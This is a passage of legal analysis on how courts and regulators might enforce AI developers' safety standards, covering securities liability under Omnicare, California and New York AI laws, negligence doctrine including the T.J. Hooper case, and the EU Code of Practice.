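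*Omnicare* may come to apply directly to statements in Anthropic's prospectus. Once a US share registration takes effect, investors who buy the shares can sue over misleading statements in it, including opinions. They would be suing for financial losses, so a misleading statement about safety would support a claim only if it was also important to investors.

A developer's claim to have met a judgement term can be false, but usually because it misrepresents the developer's judgement rather than the danger. The developer may not have made the judgement, may not have believed it, or may have lacked the support readers would assume. SB 53 goes further than the good-faith test in contract law, because a developer that has made a misleading statement escapes a penalty only if it was both sincere and reasonable.

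### How courts deal with "reasonable care"

Courts can enforce vague standards. Drivers, doctors and manufacturers all have to take reasonable care, though no statute lists what that means in every situation. Courts decide case by case, using relevant documents that each side has to disclose, expert testimony about what a careful person would have done, and earlier rulings that narrow the range of plausible answers.

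Courts can even find a whole industry careless. In the *T.J. Hooper* case of 1932, a US appeals court held a tug owner liable for barges lost in a storm because its tugs had no working radios to receive weather warnings. Most owners did not supply such radios, but the court did not accept this as an excuse. A court taking the same approach would not excuse Google DeepMind merely because its security matched other developers'.

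The main difference is that the defendant in a negligence case does not set the standard they are judged by. A surgeon cannot avoid liability by showing that the hospital found the operation acceptable. California and New York both state in their opening findings that collective safety will depend partly on developers "taking due care", but neither made this a duty. New York's original law came close, because the phrase "unreasonable risk" would have let a court compare the developer with a careful developer.

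The EU is closer to this model. Under the Code, measures are "appropriate" if they are suitable and necessary for managing the risk, whether or not the developer is satisfied with them. The Code also requires safeguards to be "sufficiently robust under adversarial pressure". The Commission could disagree with a signatory on either point, and would have to consider negligence before imposing a fine.

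Disclosure is the most developed of the courts' three tools here, at least in Europe, where the AI Office receives the developer's justification for accepting the risk before or soon after a release. In California, an enforcer may have to start from a whistleblower's report or a public discrepancy.

Expert witnesses are also available. METR has already examined whether Anthropic's evidence supports its risk ratings, and the Commission has a scientific panel to advise it. But experts need access to private evidence, and regulators need staff who can question the companies' own specialists. When the Commission published the Code, the independent experts who had led the drafting of its safety chapter urged the Commission to expand the AI Office's safety unit to 100 people, warning that the unit's existing staff were excellent but few.

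By early December 2026, no court was known to have ruled on an AI developer's acceptance standard, and the Commission had not announced a formal case under these rules. There is therefore no precedent yet for arguing that a new release is clearly better or worse than an earlier one. The first rulings may do little to clarify acceptance standards if they concern missing reports or late disclosures, which are easier to prove.

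The two state laws create no right for private citizens to sue a developer for breaking its safety framework, but both preserve duties and remedies under other laws, so victims of a disaster might still bring ordinary negligence claims. They would have to show that the developer's carelessness helped cause their injuries. They could use the framework and internal test results as evidence, but the court would ask whether the developer had taken reasonable care, not whether its chief executive had found the risk acceptable.

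The EU Code might help a court answer that question even outside Europe. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, suggests that the Code's safety chapter, as a minimum standard of practice, may indicate the norms that shape expectations worldwide. A developer that released a model with no safety margin would then have to explain why it omitted a precaution that its competitors had promised to take.
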